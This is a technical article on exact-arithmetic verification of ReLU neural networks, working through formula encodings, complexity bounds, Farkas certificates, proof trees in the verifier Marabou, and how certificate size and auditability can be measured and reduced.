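# Proof size and auditability in exact arithmetic verification of neural networks

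## Neural networks as formulas over the real numbers

Exact verification proves statements about a trained neural network using logic and exact arithmetic, without rounding. A program called a verifier takes the network and a statement such as "no input in this range gives an output above 1", turns both into a formula over the real numbers, and decides whether the formula has a solution. Some verifiers also produce a certificate, which is data that a second, independent program can use to confirm the answer. Anyone relying on that answer, such as an engineer approving an aircraft controller, will want to know how long the certificate is and how auditable the verification is, meaning how far a person can confirm the statement proved, the checking program and the argument itself. Certificate length and auditability both depend on the formula the verifier starts from.

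### Networks and their properties

A feedforward neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, built in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a layer as f(A·x + b), where x is the layer's input, the matrix A holds the weights, the vector b holds the biases and f is the activation. Much of the verification literature deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise.

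Training chooses the weights and biases, and verification starts once they no longer change. They are then rational numbers, since a floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, and exact arithmetic can take them over without loss. (The deployed network still rounds its own sums as it runs; the formula describes the network without that rounding.)

Verification deals with claims that have a precise form, usually a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a dog", and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write an input-output property as "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))". One of their examples comes from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance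 system and the source of the field's oldest benchmark. The network receives five measurements of its own aircraft and an intruder and returns one of five advisories. Its engineers required, among other things, that it never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing in. Robustness has the same form, since it requires every input within a distance ε of a given image to produce an output within δ of that image's output.

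A much smaller network will serve as the running example. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)        h2 = ReLU(−x)        y = h1 + h2
```

The weights into the two neurons are 1 and −1, both weights into the output are 1, and all the biases are 0. The network computes the absolute value of x. Property A is y ≤ 1, and property B is h1 − h2 − x ≤ 1/10. Both hold. B holds with a margin of 1/10 because h1 − h2 always equals x, so the left side is always 0. Property B refers directly to the hidden neurons. Logical formulas allow this, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the standard format for giving properties to verifiers, cannot express such a property.

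### From neurons to a formula

A quantifier-free formula joins equations and inequalities, its atoms, with "and", "or" and "not", and contains no "for all" or "there exists". A ReLU neuron with incoming sum z and output h becomes four atoms:

```
(z ≤ 0 and h = 0)  or  (z > 0 and h = z)
```

Applied to both neurons, and with the input range and the output added, this gives the whole network:

```
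      −1 ≤ x  and  x ≤ 1
and   ( (x ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)  or  (x > 0 and h1 = x) )
and   ( (x ≥ 0 and h2 = 0)  or  (x < 0 and h2 = −x) )
and   y = h1 + h2
```

These eleven atoms have a solution for every allowed input, and each solution is a complete record of one run. For example, the values x = −1/2, h1 = 0, h2 = 1/2, y = 1/2 satisfy the formula, and changing any one of h1, h2 or y makes the formula false.

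Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that the construction works for any activation whose graph consists of finitely many straight pieces with rational coefficients. Each piece contributes a condition of the form "h = a·z + b and z lies between α and β", and the number of pieces depends only on the activation. Joining the formulas for all neurons with "and" gives a quantifier-free formula whose size is linear in the size of the network. Wurm lists ReLU, leaky ReLU, the identity, the sign function and every rational step function among the suitable activations.

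Linear size helps a computer process the formula but does little to help a person read it. The sums contain one product for each weight, so a network with ten million weights gives a formula with at least ten million terms. The formula stays that short only because every neuron's value has its own variable. Removing h1 and h2 from the running example leaves "(x ≤ 0 and y = −x) or (x > 0 and y = x)", which happens to be shorter. But removing the variables this way for a large network requires a separate case for each combination of active and inactive neurons that can occur, and 300 ReLUs have 2^300 conceivable combinations, about 10^90.

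It is also easy to get an encoding slightly wrong. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, express f = ReLU(b) as two equivalences: f = b exactly when b > 0, and f = 0 exactly when b ≤ 0. These contradict each other at b = 0, where the second requires f = 0, which makes f equal to b, and the first allows that only when b is positive. The paper's theorems still hold, because a correct formula can be substituted, but a verifier that used the printed formula could accept false claims. Suppose someone claimed that the running example always has y > 0. The only counterexample is x = 0, and the encoding excludes exactly that input, so the verifier would report that the claim holds. An independent check that started from the formula would not catch the error.

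### SAT, UNSAT and what each can show

A verifier searches for a violation by adding the negation of the property to the network formula and asking whether the result has a solution. This question is called the verification query. For property A the added atom is y > 1, and for property B it is h1 − h2 − x > 1/10. SAT (satisfiable) means that a solution exists, so some allowed input breaks the property. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds. Newcomers find this confusing because the negative answer is the one they want. It is also inconvenient in practice, because VNN-LIB accepts only satisfaction queries and so, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, specification writers must negate "for all" claims by hand.

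A verifier is usually called sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always terminates. A user who cannot assume the verifier is sound is in a very different position depending on which answer it returns.

If property A were y ≤ 1/2, a verifier would answer SAT and might return x = 3/4. Running that input through the network gives h1 = 3/4, h2 = 0 and y = 3/4, which is more than 1/2. Anyone can do this check in a few seconds without knowing how the verifier found the input or whether its code has bugs.

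For the real property A the answer is UNSAT, so no single input can serve as evidence. Testing a thousand inputs would show that the output is at most 1 for those inputs, but not for the rest of the interval. A proof has to cover all inputs together. If x > 0, then h1 = x and h2 = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. If x = 0, then h1, h2 and y are all 0. The same cases settle property B. For a network with thousands of neurons, the verifier has to write such an argument in a form that a machine can check. The basic building block of these proofs for ReLU networks is the Farkas vector, a list of multipliers that combines linear constraints into an evident contradiction.

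### Three kinds of arithmetic

The running example uses only linear real arithmetic, in which formulas may add variables and multiply them by constants but not by one another. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) gives y = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 7 as an example of a linear equation and y = 5x₁·x₂ − 3 as a nonlinear one. Robustness stays linear if the distance uses absolute differences, such as their sum or maximum, but not if it is Euclidean, because Euclidean distance involves squares.

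Polynomial real arithmetic allows products of variables. A network with the activation z² needs it, and so does a ReLU network if its weights are treated as variables. Wurm, for example, considers faults in the memory that stores a network's parameters, and asks whether some small change to them could lead to a violation. The weights are then variables that multiply the values of neurons, which are also variables, so the formula is polynomial even though the activation has not changed.

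A third group of activations uses the exponential function. The sigmoid maps any real number z to e^z / (1 + e^z), which lies between 0 and 1, and Bollig writes it as the constraint y·(1 + e^z) = e^z. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has a similar form. Softmax, which turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials.

| Arithmetic | What its formulas may contain | Activations | Decision procedure |
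|---|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic | sums, and products with constants | ReLU, leaky ReLU, identity, sign, step functions | exists |
| Polynomial real arithmetic | also products of variables | polynomials such as z² | exists |
| Reals with the exponential function | also e^t for any term t | sigmoid, tanh, softmax | unknown |

A decision procedure is an algorithm that stops with the correct answer on every formula of a given kind. Alfred Tarski found one for polynomial real arithmetic, which includes linear real arithmetic. It is still unknown whether one exists when the exponential function is added, a question called Tarski's exponential function problem.

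Tarski's method uses quantifier elimination, which rewrites a formula containing "there exists" or "for all" as an equivalent formula without them. For example, "there exists an x such that y > x²" is equivalent to "y > 0". If y is positive, x = 0 satisfies the inequality, and if y is zero or negative, no x does, because squares are never negative. When every variable in a formula is quantified, eliminating the quantifiers leaves only comparisons between specific numbers, which a computer can evaluate.

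In the running example, the possible outputs are the values of y for which some x, h1 and h2 satisfy the network formula. Eliminating x, h1 and h2 gives 0 ≤ y and y ≤ 1. Property A follows directly from these bounds. A reader who wants to know why the bounds hold still has to follow the elimination steps or trust the program that carried them out.

Even in the linear case, the general method takes a lot of computation. Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*, gave an elimination procedure for addition and order whose running time has a doubly exponential bound, 2^(2^(cn)), for a sentence of length n and a constant c. They also showed that a sentence keeps its truth value if each quantifier ranges only over a suitable finite set of rational numbers. A second procedure based on this fact uses exponential space.

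### How hard the questions are

Those bounds cover sentences with any arrangement of quantifiers. A verification query uses only existential quantifiers, since it asks whether some values satisfy a quantifier-free formula, and for ReLU networks this makes it NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a witness of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time, both measured against the length of the question. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

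The obvious witness for SAT is the counterexample itself. An earlier published proof used this witness, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that it gave no bound on the number of digits needed to write down the real numbers in the input. Their repair instead uses the pattern of active and inactive neurons as the witness. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU becomes a linear equation and an inequality, leaving a linear program, a system of linear constraints that known algorithms solve in polynomial time. In the journal version, they recover the missing bound on the inputs as a corollary. Whenever a ReLU network violates a linear property, there is therefore a counterexample of manageable length for an auditor to check.

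To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, Sälzer and Lange translate logical puzzles into networks. The puzzle, 3SAT, asks whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three statements be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) equals 0 when all three statements are false and 1 otherwise. Adding up the clauses and requiring the sum to equal their number encodes the puzzle. The remaining trouble is that a network accepts 0.3 as readily as 0 or 1. A small component deals with this by computing

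```
ReLU(r − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − r) − 1/2
```

which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. (The earlier proof used a component with a small tolerance, and it let other inputs through as well.) Apart from the shifts by one half, this is the running example. Two ReLUs that compute an absolute value are enough to force a continuous input to make a discrete choice, and many such choices together produce the hardness.

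Restricting the shape of the network hardly makes verification easier. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with a single layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the problem remains NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide. If the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by trying every activation pattern. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be far easier to verify than one constructed to encode a 3SAT instance.

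The property holds when the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT). Deciding whether it holds is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short witness. These results do not provide a short witness for UNSAT.

Some properties need more than one kind of quantifier. A backdoor in an image classifier is a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, that forces a chosen label whatever the rest of the image shows. A network has such a backdoor if *there exists* a patch such that *for all* images carrying it, the network outputs the chosen label. Sontag's theorem, proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985), covers questions of this kind. It states that deciding sentences of real addition and order with k − 1 switches between "there exists" and "for all" is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes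 with NP and coNP at the first level, and each further switch of quantifier moves a question up one level.

Wurm combines the theorem with the linear-size formula. Each neuron needs a variable, but the inputs determine its value, so the variable can share those inputs' quantifier without adding a switch. The quantifiers in the property therefore set an upper limit on the rung. Property A has a single "for all" and belongs to coNP. Monotonicity, the requirement that an output never fall when a given input rises, also belongs to coNP because it compares two copies of the network under one "for all". The backdoor question has one switch and is on the second rung.

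Showing that a problem is as hard as its level allows requires a separate proof. Wurm gives one for patches whose pixels take values from a finite list. For patches with arbitrary real values, the theorem still gives an upper bound, but the matching lower bound is open.

The rung also affects what a certificate must contain. To confirm that a backdoor exists, an auditor needs the patch and an UNSAT proof that the network assigns the chosen label to every image carrying it. Confirming that no backdoor exists requires a proof that every possible patch fails on at least one image.

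All of this assumes linear arithmetic. When variables can be multiplied together, the same arrangements of quantifiers define a separate hierarchy of complexity classes, called the real hierarchy, as the catalogue *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) records. Wurm's question about faulty weights is complete for the lowest existential level of this hierarchy, even when every neuron computes the identity. Ordinary verification of such a network, with its weights fixed, takes only polynomial time.

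## Farkas certificates for ReLU networks

Fixing the phase of every ReLU leaves a linear system. A verifier can therefore prove UNSAT by showing that a set of linear systems covers every run of the network and that none of them has a solution. A Farkas vector certifies that one such system has no solution.

### Adding constraints until they contradict

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives a small example with two neurons. On one part of the input range their outputs p and q are at most 1/8 each, and a violation of the property would need p + q ≥ 1/3. Rewriting that condition with ≤ and adding the three lines gives:

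```
  p        ≤   1/8      × 1
      q    ≤   1/8      × 1
 −p − q    ≤  −1/3      × 1
 --------------------------
  0        ≤  −1/12
```

Adding the three conditions gives 0 ≤ −1/12, which is false, so no p and q can meet all three. This part of the range therefore contains no violation, and the multipliers (1, 1, 1) are a Farkas vector.

In general, the system has the form M·v ≤ b, where v lists the variables. A Farkas vector λ has no negative entries, makes all the variables cancel (λᵀM = 0), and leaves a negative number on the right (λᵀb < 0). By the Farkas lemma, the system has no solution exactly when such a vector exists. If M and b are rational, λ can be rational too, so a checker can check it without rounding.

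The harder half of the lemma is that every unsolvable system has a Farkas vector. A verifier depends on this half because it guarantees that there is a vector to put in the certificate. An auditor needs only the easier half, that a Farkas vector proves the system unsolvable, which follows from the addition above. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a checker in the theorem prover Imandra and formally proved only this easier half.

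The check is mechanical and can catch errors in published certificates. In another of Gokavarapu's examples, the constraints are x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, p ≤ x₁/4 and q ≤ x₂/4, and the supposed violation is p + q ≥ 7/12. The paper gives the multipliers (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and reports that the checking algorithm accepts them. The algorithm would reject them, because the terms −x₁/4 and −x₂/4 do not cancel. The vector (1/4, 1/4, 1, 1, 1) works and gives 0 ≤ −1/12. Multiplying a Farkas vector by a positive number keeps it valid, so (1, 1, 4, 4, 4) also works and is easier to read.

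### Equations with bounded variables

Verifiers usually store a query as equations plus a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, adapted the Farkas lemma to this form and built it into the verifier Marabou. The constraints are M·v = 0 and l ≤ v ≤ u. (A bias enters as an extra variable whose two bounds are equal.) They have no solution exactly when some vector w, with one entry per equation, passes this test:

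```
1. Compute   wᵀ·M·v  =  c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ
2. Put in the upper bound of xᵢ where cᵢ > 0 and the lower bound where cᵢ < 0
3. Accept if the result is negative
```

The equations force the combination to equal 0, while the bounds force it below 0. Entries of w may be negative because an equation remains true when multiplied by a negative number. The vector needs no entries for the bounds because the sign of each cᵢ determines which bound to use. Desmartin and colleagues show how to convert w into an ordinary Farkas vector by multiplying each bound used by the absolute value of its coefficient. The checker computes one matrix product and tests one sign, without searching or dividing.

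Property B of the running example, h1 − h2 − x ≤ 1/10, shows the test at work. The encoding here follows Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, who give each ReLU an auxiliary variable a for the difference between its output and its incoming sum. This difference is never negative. With g for the left side of property B, the equations and bounds are:

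```
E1:   h1 − x − a1 = 0              −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
E2:   h2 + x − a2 = 0               0 ≤ h1, h2 ≤ 1
E3:   h1 − h2 − x − g = 0           0 ≤ a1, a2 ≤ 2
                                 1/10 ≤ g ≤ 2
```

The actual violation is g > 1/10, but ruling out g ≥ 1/10 is enough. The vector w = (−1, 0, 1) subtracts E1 from E3 and leaves −h2 + a1 − g. Its largest value is 0 + 2 − 1/10 = 19/10, so the test fails. Every other vector fails as well, because the system has a solution: x = 0, h1 = 1/2, h2 = 0, a1 = 1/2, a2 = 0, g = 1/2. No run of the network produces these values, since ReLU(0) is 0 and not 1/2. The linear constraints omit the requirement that at least one of h and a is zero for each ReLU. A proof has to add that information, either by approximating the ReLU more closely or by splitting into cases.

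### The triangle relaxation proves property A

Suppose a neuron's incoming sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU over this range is a flat segment followed by a rising one. Joining its two ends gives a triangle, which Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, described with three linear constraints:

```
h ≥ 0        h ≥ z        h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)
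```

This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. It also contains points off the graph, so it is a relaxation. Any property that holds throughout the triangle holds for the ReLU, but a property that holds for the ReLU can fail elsewhere in the triangle.

In the running example both incoming sums range from −1 to 1. The upper side of the triangle gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2 for the second. Adding these to the definition of the output proves property A:

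```
 y − h1 − h2          ≤  0        × 1
     h1       − x/2   ≤  1/2      × 1
          h2  + x/2   ≤  1/2      × 1
 ------------------------------------
 y                    ≤  1
```

The proof has no case splits, and a reader can check it by hand. Its multipliers differ slightly from a Farkas vector because the weighted sum is the desired inequality rather than a contradiction. Gokavarapu calls such a list of multipliers an entailment certificate. A certificate that M·v ≤ b implies c·v ≤ τ consists of non-negative multipliers λ with λᵀM = cᵀ and λᵀb ≤ τ. Linear programming duality guarantees that one exists whenever M·v ≤ b has a solution and implies c·v ≤ τ.

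Entailment certificates suit property A because its bound is tight. The output equals 1 at x = 1 and x = −1, so replacing the violation y > 1 with y ≥ 1 would change the result from UNSAT to SAT. Adding the strict inequality to the three lines gives 0 < 0, a contradiction that the ordinary test would miss because it requires a negative number. Desmartin and colleagues prove a version of the lemma for this case, in which a total of zero suffices if at least one strict inequality has a positive multiplier.

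An entailment certificate can also make a case split unnecessary. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, a neuron receives s = −2x − 1/5, with x between 0 and 1. Adding twice the inequality −x ≤ 0 to s + 2x ≤ −1/5 gives s ≤ −1/5. The neuron is therefore always inactive, and its ReLU can be replaced by 0 for the rest of the proof.

### Property B needs two cases

The false solution found earlier also lies inside both triangles. At x = 0, the triangles allow h1 = 1/2 and h2 = 0, which gives h1 − h2 − x = 1/2, above 1/10. The triangle relaxation therefore leaves property B undecided, although B is true. In general, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains, a verifier that uses only a relaxation is sound but not complete.

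Marabou deals with such a gap by splitting on a ReLU. Splitting on the first neuron separates x ≥ 0, where a1 = 0, from x ≤ 0, where h1 = 0. Each case now has a Farkas vector:

```
Active:     x ≥ 0, a1 = 0          w = (−1, 0, 1)
            E3 − E1:  −h2 + a1 − g
            largest value:  0 + 0 − 1/10  =  −1/10

Inactive:   x ≤ 0, h1 = 0          w = (0, 1, 1)
            E3 + E2:   h1 − a2 − g
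            largest value:  0 − 0 − 1/10  =  −1/10
```

The active case uses the same vector that failed before the split. It works now because the split lowers the upper bound of a1 from 2 to 0. The same two combinations also give g = −h2 when the neuron is active and g = −a2 when it is inactive. In both cases g is at most 0, so the proof would work for any positive number in place of 1/10. Both cases include x = 0. This overlap is harmless, but a gap between the cases would leave some inputs uncovered by the proof.

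### Proof trees and lemmas

For a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting until every case has a Farkas vector, and the certificate records the splits as a proof tree. The root is the original query, each internal node splits on one ReLU and has a child for each phase, and each leaf holds a vector w. The proof of property B has one split and two leaves. Each split can double the number of cases, so the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

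Verifiers avoid many splits by deriving tighter bounds from the ReLUs themselves. These bounds need their own entries in the certificate, as a proof of property A without the triangle's upper side shows. The equation y = h1 + h2 and the bounds h1 ≤ 1 and h2 ≤ 1 give only y ≤ 2, so the proof splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, h1 = 0 and so y ≤ 1. If it is active, the proof still needs h2 = 0. The linear constraints do not imply this, since they allow x = 1/2, h2 = 1 and a2 = 3/2. It follows from the second ReLU, whose input −x is at most 0 in this case.

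The certificate therefore includes a lemma, which is a bound with its own justification. Isac and colleagues describe a lemma as a ground bound together with a learned bound, here −x ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 0. The certificate contains a vector that proves the ground bound, and it records which rule derives the learned bound from the ground bound. With this lemma, the active leaf also gives y ≤ 1, which completes the proof.

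The 2022 paper by Isac and colleagues lists five such rules for a ReLU with incoming sum z and output h:

| If the proof has | it may conclude |
|---|---|
| a positive lower bound on h | the same lower bound on z |
| a positive lower bound on z | the same lower bound on h |
| an upper bound on h | the same upper bound on z |
| an upper bound on z that is zero or negative | h ≤ 0 |
| a positive upper bound on z | the same upper bound on h |

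The list of rules has to be fixed in advance because the checker accepts a lemma only if it matches a rule on the list. If the encoding includes the auxiliary variable a, the third rule follows from z = h − a and a ≥ 0, so an ordinary Farkas vector can prove it.

To check a whole tree, the checker first confirms that the root matches the original query, then visits each node. At each split, it confirms that the children are the two phases of a ReLU in the network and updates the bounds accordingly. It checks every lemma before using the learned bound, and it runs the test on w at every leaf. It rejects the certificate if any check fails.

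### Where the vectors come from

Producing the vectors takes little extra work because Marabou solves its linear systems with the Simplex algorithm, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. When Simplex reaches an equation that no values within the variables' bounds can satisfy, the multipliers used to derive it from the original equations form the vector w.

Tightened bounds complicate this, since a single run can derive many thousands of them and most never contribute to a contradiction. Isac and colleagues therefore store only one vector for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When the verifier tightens a bound, it replaces the old vector with one that derives the new bound directly from the bounds of the query and the splits. Memory use is proportional to the number of variables times the number of equations, regardless of how many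 bounds the verifier derives.

Their worked example has two inputs, with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first neuron receives z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs h₁. The second receives z₂ = −2h₁. If both neurons are active, the verifier derives z₁ ≥ 1, then h₁ ≥ 1, then z₂ ≤ −2, which contradicts z₂ ≥ 0. The certificate replaces these steps with the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), which produces −2x₁ + 2x₂ − z₂, with a largest value of −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. The certificate is shorter than the three steps but harder to follow, because its five numbers don't explain the contradiction.

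The published tree for this example has two splits and three leaves, but none of the splits are necessary. The example also assumes z₁ ≤ 1/2, and the inputs already force z₁ ≥ 1, so the vector (−1, 0, 0) gives a contradiction at the root. Desmartin and colleagues' example tree has one split and one lemma, and a single vector at its root would also be enough. Both trees are meant to illustrate the mechanism, and Isac and colleagues note that the same query can have many proof trees. A checker accepts both the long and short versions, so an accepted certificate may contain much that the result does not depend on.

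### How many constraints one leaf needs

Gokavarapu proves that if a system M·v ≤ b in d variables has no solution, then some Farkas vector for it has at most d + 1 nonzero entries, regardless of the number of constraints. An infeasible leaf with thousands of constraints therefore has a certificate that uses at most d + 1 of them.

A Farkas certificate needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, where d is the number of variables that must cancel. If the multipliers are scaled to add up to 1, they satisfy d + 1 equations, one for each variable and one for the total. The valid lists of multipliers then form a polytope, and λᵀb is smallest at one of its vertices, where at most d + 1 multipliers can be nonzero. Solving one more linear program finds such a vertex.

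The proof of property B has six variables, so seven inequalities are always enough for a leaf. The active leaf uses five: one direction each of E1 and E3, and the bounds on h2, a1 and g.

For a real network, d includes at least one variable for every neuron, so d + 1 inequalities can still be far too many for a person to read. The bound is much smaller for a leaf that fixes the phase of every ReLU, because each neuron's value is then a linear function of the inputs, and substituting these functions leaves only the inputs as variables. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so six inequalities would be enough for any such leaf. In the running example with x ≥ 0, substitution gives h1 = x and h2 = 0, and the violation of property B becomes 0 ≥ 1/10, which needs no multipliers. However, the coefficients now combine weights from every layer, so they can be very long fractions that the checker must recompute.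 Fixing every phase can also require many more leaves.

The theorem limits the number of constraints in each leaf, but not the number of leaves or the length of the fractions. Gokavarapu's December 2025 preprint gives worked examples but no measurements, so it does not show how much shorter such certificates would be in practice.

### Proof length depends on the rules

Property A's proof has one leaf if the triangle is available, and two leaves and a lemma if it is not. Property B can also be proved without its split, but only with many more steps. Ehlers adds the violation to the relaxed constraints, uses linear programming to tighten the bounds of every variable, and redraws the triangles with the new bounds. These steps can be repeated.

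Suppose x currently lies between −r and r. The redrawn triangle gives h1 ≤ (x + r)/2, and a violation requires h1 − h2 − x ≥ 1/10. Combining these two inequalities with h2 ≥ 0 gives x ≤ r − 1/5, and combining them with h2 ≥ −x gives x ≥ 1/5 − r. Each round cuts 1/5 from both ends of the range. After five rounds only x = 0 is left, where h1 is 0 and no violation is possible. With a margin of 1/1000, the same argument would take 500 rounds. It would never finish for the exact statement h1 − h2 − x ≤ 0, while the proof by cases would still have two leaves.

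With a stronger rule, a checker could prove property B in one step. The rule is the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which holds for every z and would let the checker replace h1 − h2 with x.

| Property | Rules used | Leaves | Stored besides the leaf vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | triangle | 1 | nothing |
| A | splits and lemmas | 2 | one lemma |
| B | splits | 2 | nothing |
| B | triangle, redrawn after each round | 1 | ten bounds on x, one on h1 |
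| B | ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z | 1 | nothing |

Other rules let one part of a tree reuse work from another. If a contradiction depends on only a few of the chosen phases, that combination of phases is impossible everywhere in the tree. Ehlers's solver records such combinations and skips them. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) attaches the phases to the Farkas vector so that a checker can confirm that the combination is impossible. It also adds a rule for merging bounds. For example, both leaves of property B prove g ≤ 0, so a proof could record that bound once at the root and use it elsewhere. The paper outlines experiments but does not report any.

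Experiments can partly answer how far better relaxations can replace splits in real networks. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best results that a broad family of relaxations, including the triangle, could give on image classifiers. Even these results left most of the gap between what existing relaxed verifiers could prove and what a standard attack could break. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found a tighter relaxation by considering all the inputs of a neuron separately instead of only their weighted sum. It may need exponentially many inequalities, though an algorithm can find the useful ones quickly. It would not help with property B, because each neuron there has a single input, which makes the tighter relaxation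 the same as the triangle. The difficulty in property B is that the two neurons depend on the same x, and a relaxation that treats each neuron separately cannot express that.

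## How large the proofs are and why short ones cannot be guaranteed

The proofs of properties A and B have one or two leaves each. Certificates for trained networks contain tens or hundreds of thousands of vectors, even when the network has only a few hundred neurons. A program can shorten them considerably, but if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no method can make the proofs short for every network.

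### Measuring a proof

The simplest measure of size is the number of vectors, one for each leaf and one for each lemma. This count doesn't measure how much each vector contains. Marabou's encoding has one equation for each incoming sum, one for each auxiliary variable and one for each output, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs and five outputs has about 605 equations. Every vector has an entry for each equation. Many entries may be zero, and the checker's work depends on how many are not, because each nonzero entry adds another equation to the combination. Entries can be short numbers or very long fractions, so the number of bits is a separate measure. Checking time depends on all of these, as well as on the program and the machine.

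A certificate with fewer vectors can take much longer to check. In the proof minimization study by Isac and colleagues, the average ACAS Xu certificate had 302,021 vectors, and Marabou's own checker took 66 seconds to check it. For Cora, a set of robustness queries about an image classifier with 1,750 ReLUs, the average certificate had 49,202 vectors but took 1,633 seconds to check, longer than the verification itself. When Isac and colleagues ran a version of Marabou with new data structures that left every proof unchanged, checking became 30 percent faster on ACAS Xu and 32 percent slower on SafeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers.

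### How long the multipliers can get

Gokavarapu's limit of d + 1 nonzero multipliers says nothing about the number of digits in each one. A limit on the digits follows from the way Simplex works. The vector it finds is the solution of a square system of linear equations, so Cramer's rule gives every entry as a ratio of two determinants with the same denominator. Since a scaled vector is still valid, the certificate can drop the denominator and use whole numbers. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a k × k matrix of B-bit whole numbers has at most about

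```
k · (B + ½ · log₂ k)   bits
```

For k = 605 and B = 32, the limit is about 22,000 bits, or 6,700 decimal digits, for a single entry. Half of the equations contain only the coefficients 1 and −1, which roughly halves the limit. The limit grows polynomially with the size of the network, so long fractions alone cannot make a leaf's certificate exponentially long.

Most leaves do not need such precision. A vector w passes the test if the total is negative, and nearby vectors often pass too. In the active leaf of property B, replacing (−1, 0, 1) with (−1, 0, 0.99) changes the total from −0.1 to −0.089, which is still a contradiction. A verifier can therefore search with floating-point numbers and still produce an exact proof, if the checker repeats the final sum without rounding. The verifier can also round a lemma's bound outward to a shorter fraction, because the weaker bound is still true.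 Rounding fails when there is no slack. In the proof of property A, changing a multiplier from 1 to 0.99 gives an upper bound slightly above 1, which no longer proves the property.

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, so the checking times above do not include the extra time that exact arithmetic on long fractions would take. Numerical errors are rare. When Isac and colleagues checked more than 1.46 million leaves from 113 ACAS Xu queries in 2022, 77 leaves from 16 queries failed. They passed each failed leaf to cvc5, a general solver for logical formulas that is less prone to rounding errors. It confirmed every one as UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so the verifier's answers were right even though the vectors were wrong.

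### Removing lemmas that no leaf uses

A verifier derives bounds before it is clear which ones will be needed, so the certificate contains lemmas that no contradiction uses. At the VMCAI conference in January 2026, Isac and colleagues presented three algorithms for removing these unused lemmas. The algorithms never remove leaves, because every case needs its own contradiction.

The basic algorithm, dependency analysis, starts from a leaf's vector w and computes the combination of variables that w produces. The sign of each coefficient shows which of the variable's bounds the leaf uses. If a lemma supplied that bound, the proof needs the lemma, and the algorithm examines the lemma's vector in the same way. It considers only lemmas derived earlier, which rules out circular reasoning. When the verifier finishes a branch of the tree, it deletes every lemma from that branch that the analysis never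 reached, which frees memory while the verifier is still running.

A greedy algorithm then looks for lemmas that a vector uses but could do without. In one of the study's examples, the output is y = h2 + 2·h3, where h2 and h3 are ReLU outputs, and a violation needs y ≤ −1. The verifier's vector gives

```
−h1 + z3 − 2·h2 − 4·h3 + 2·y
```

where z3 is the incoming sum of the third neuron. With a lemma that z3 ≤ 0, the largest value is −2. Without the lemma, the original bound z3 ≤ 1 gives −1, which is still negative, so the lemma can go. In general, the algorithm calculates how much each lemma lowers the total, then discards lemmas from the smallest effect upward for as long as the total stays negative. (The printed version also allows a total of exactly zero, which would not be a contradiction at a leaf.) For a given vector, this keeps the smallest possible number of lemmas.

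A different vector would have avoided the lemma. The equation for y alone gives −h2 − 2·h3 + y, which is at most −1, because a sum of non-negative numbers cannot equal −1. All three algorithms keep the verifier's vectors, so they cannot produce this shorter argument. Isac and colleagues suggest changing the vectors as future work.

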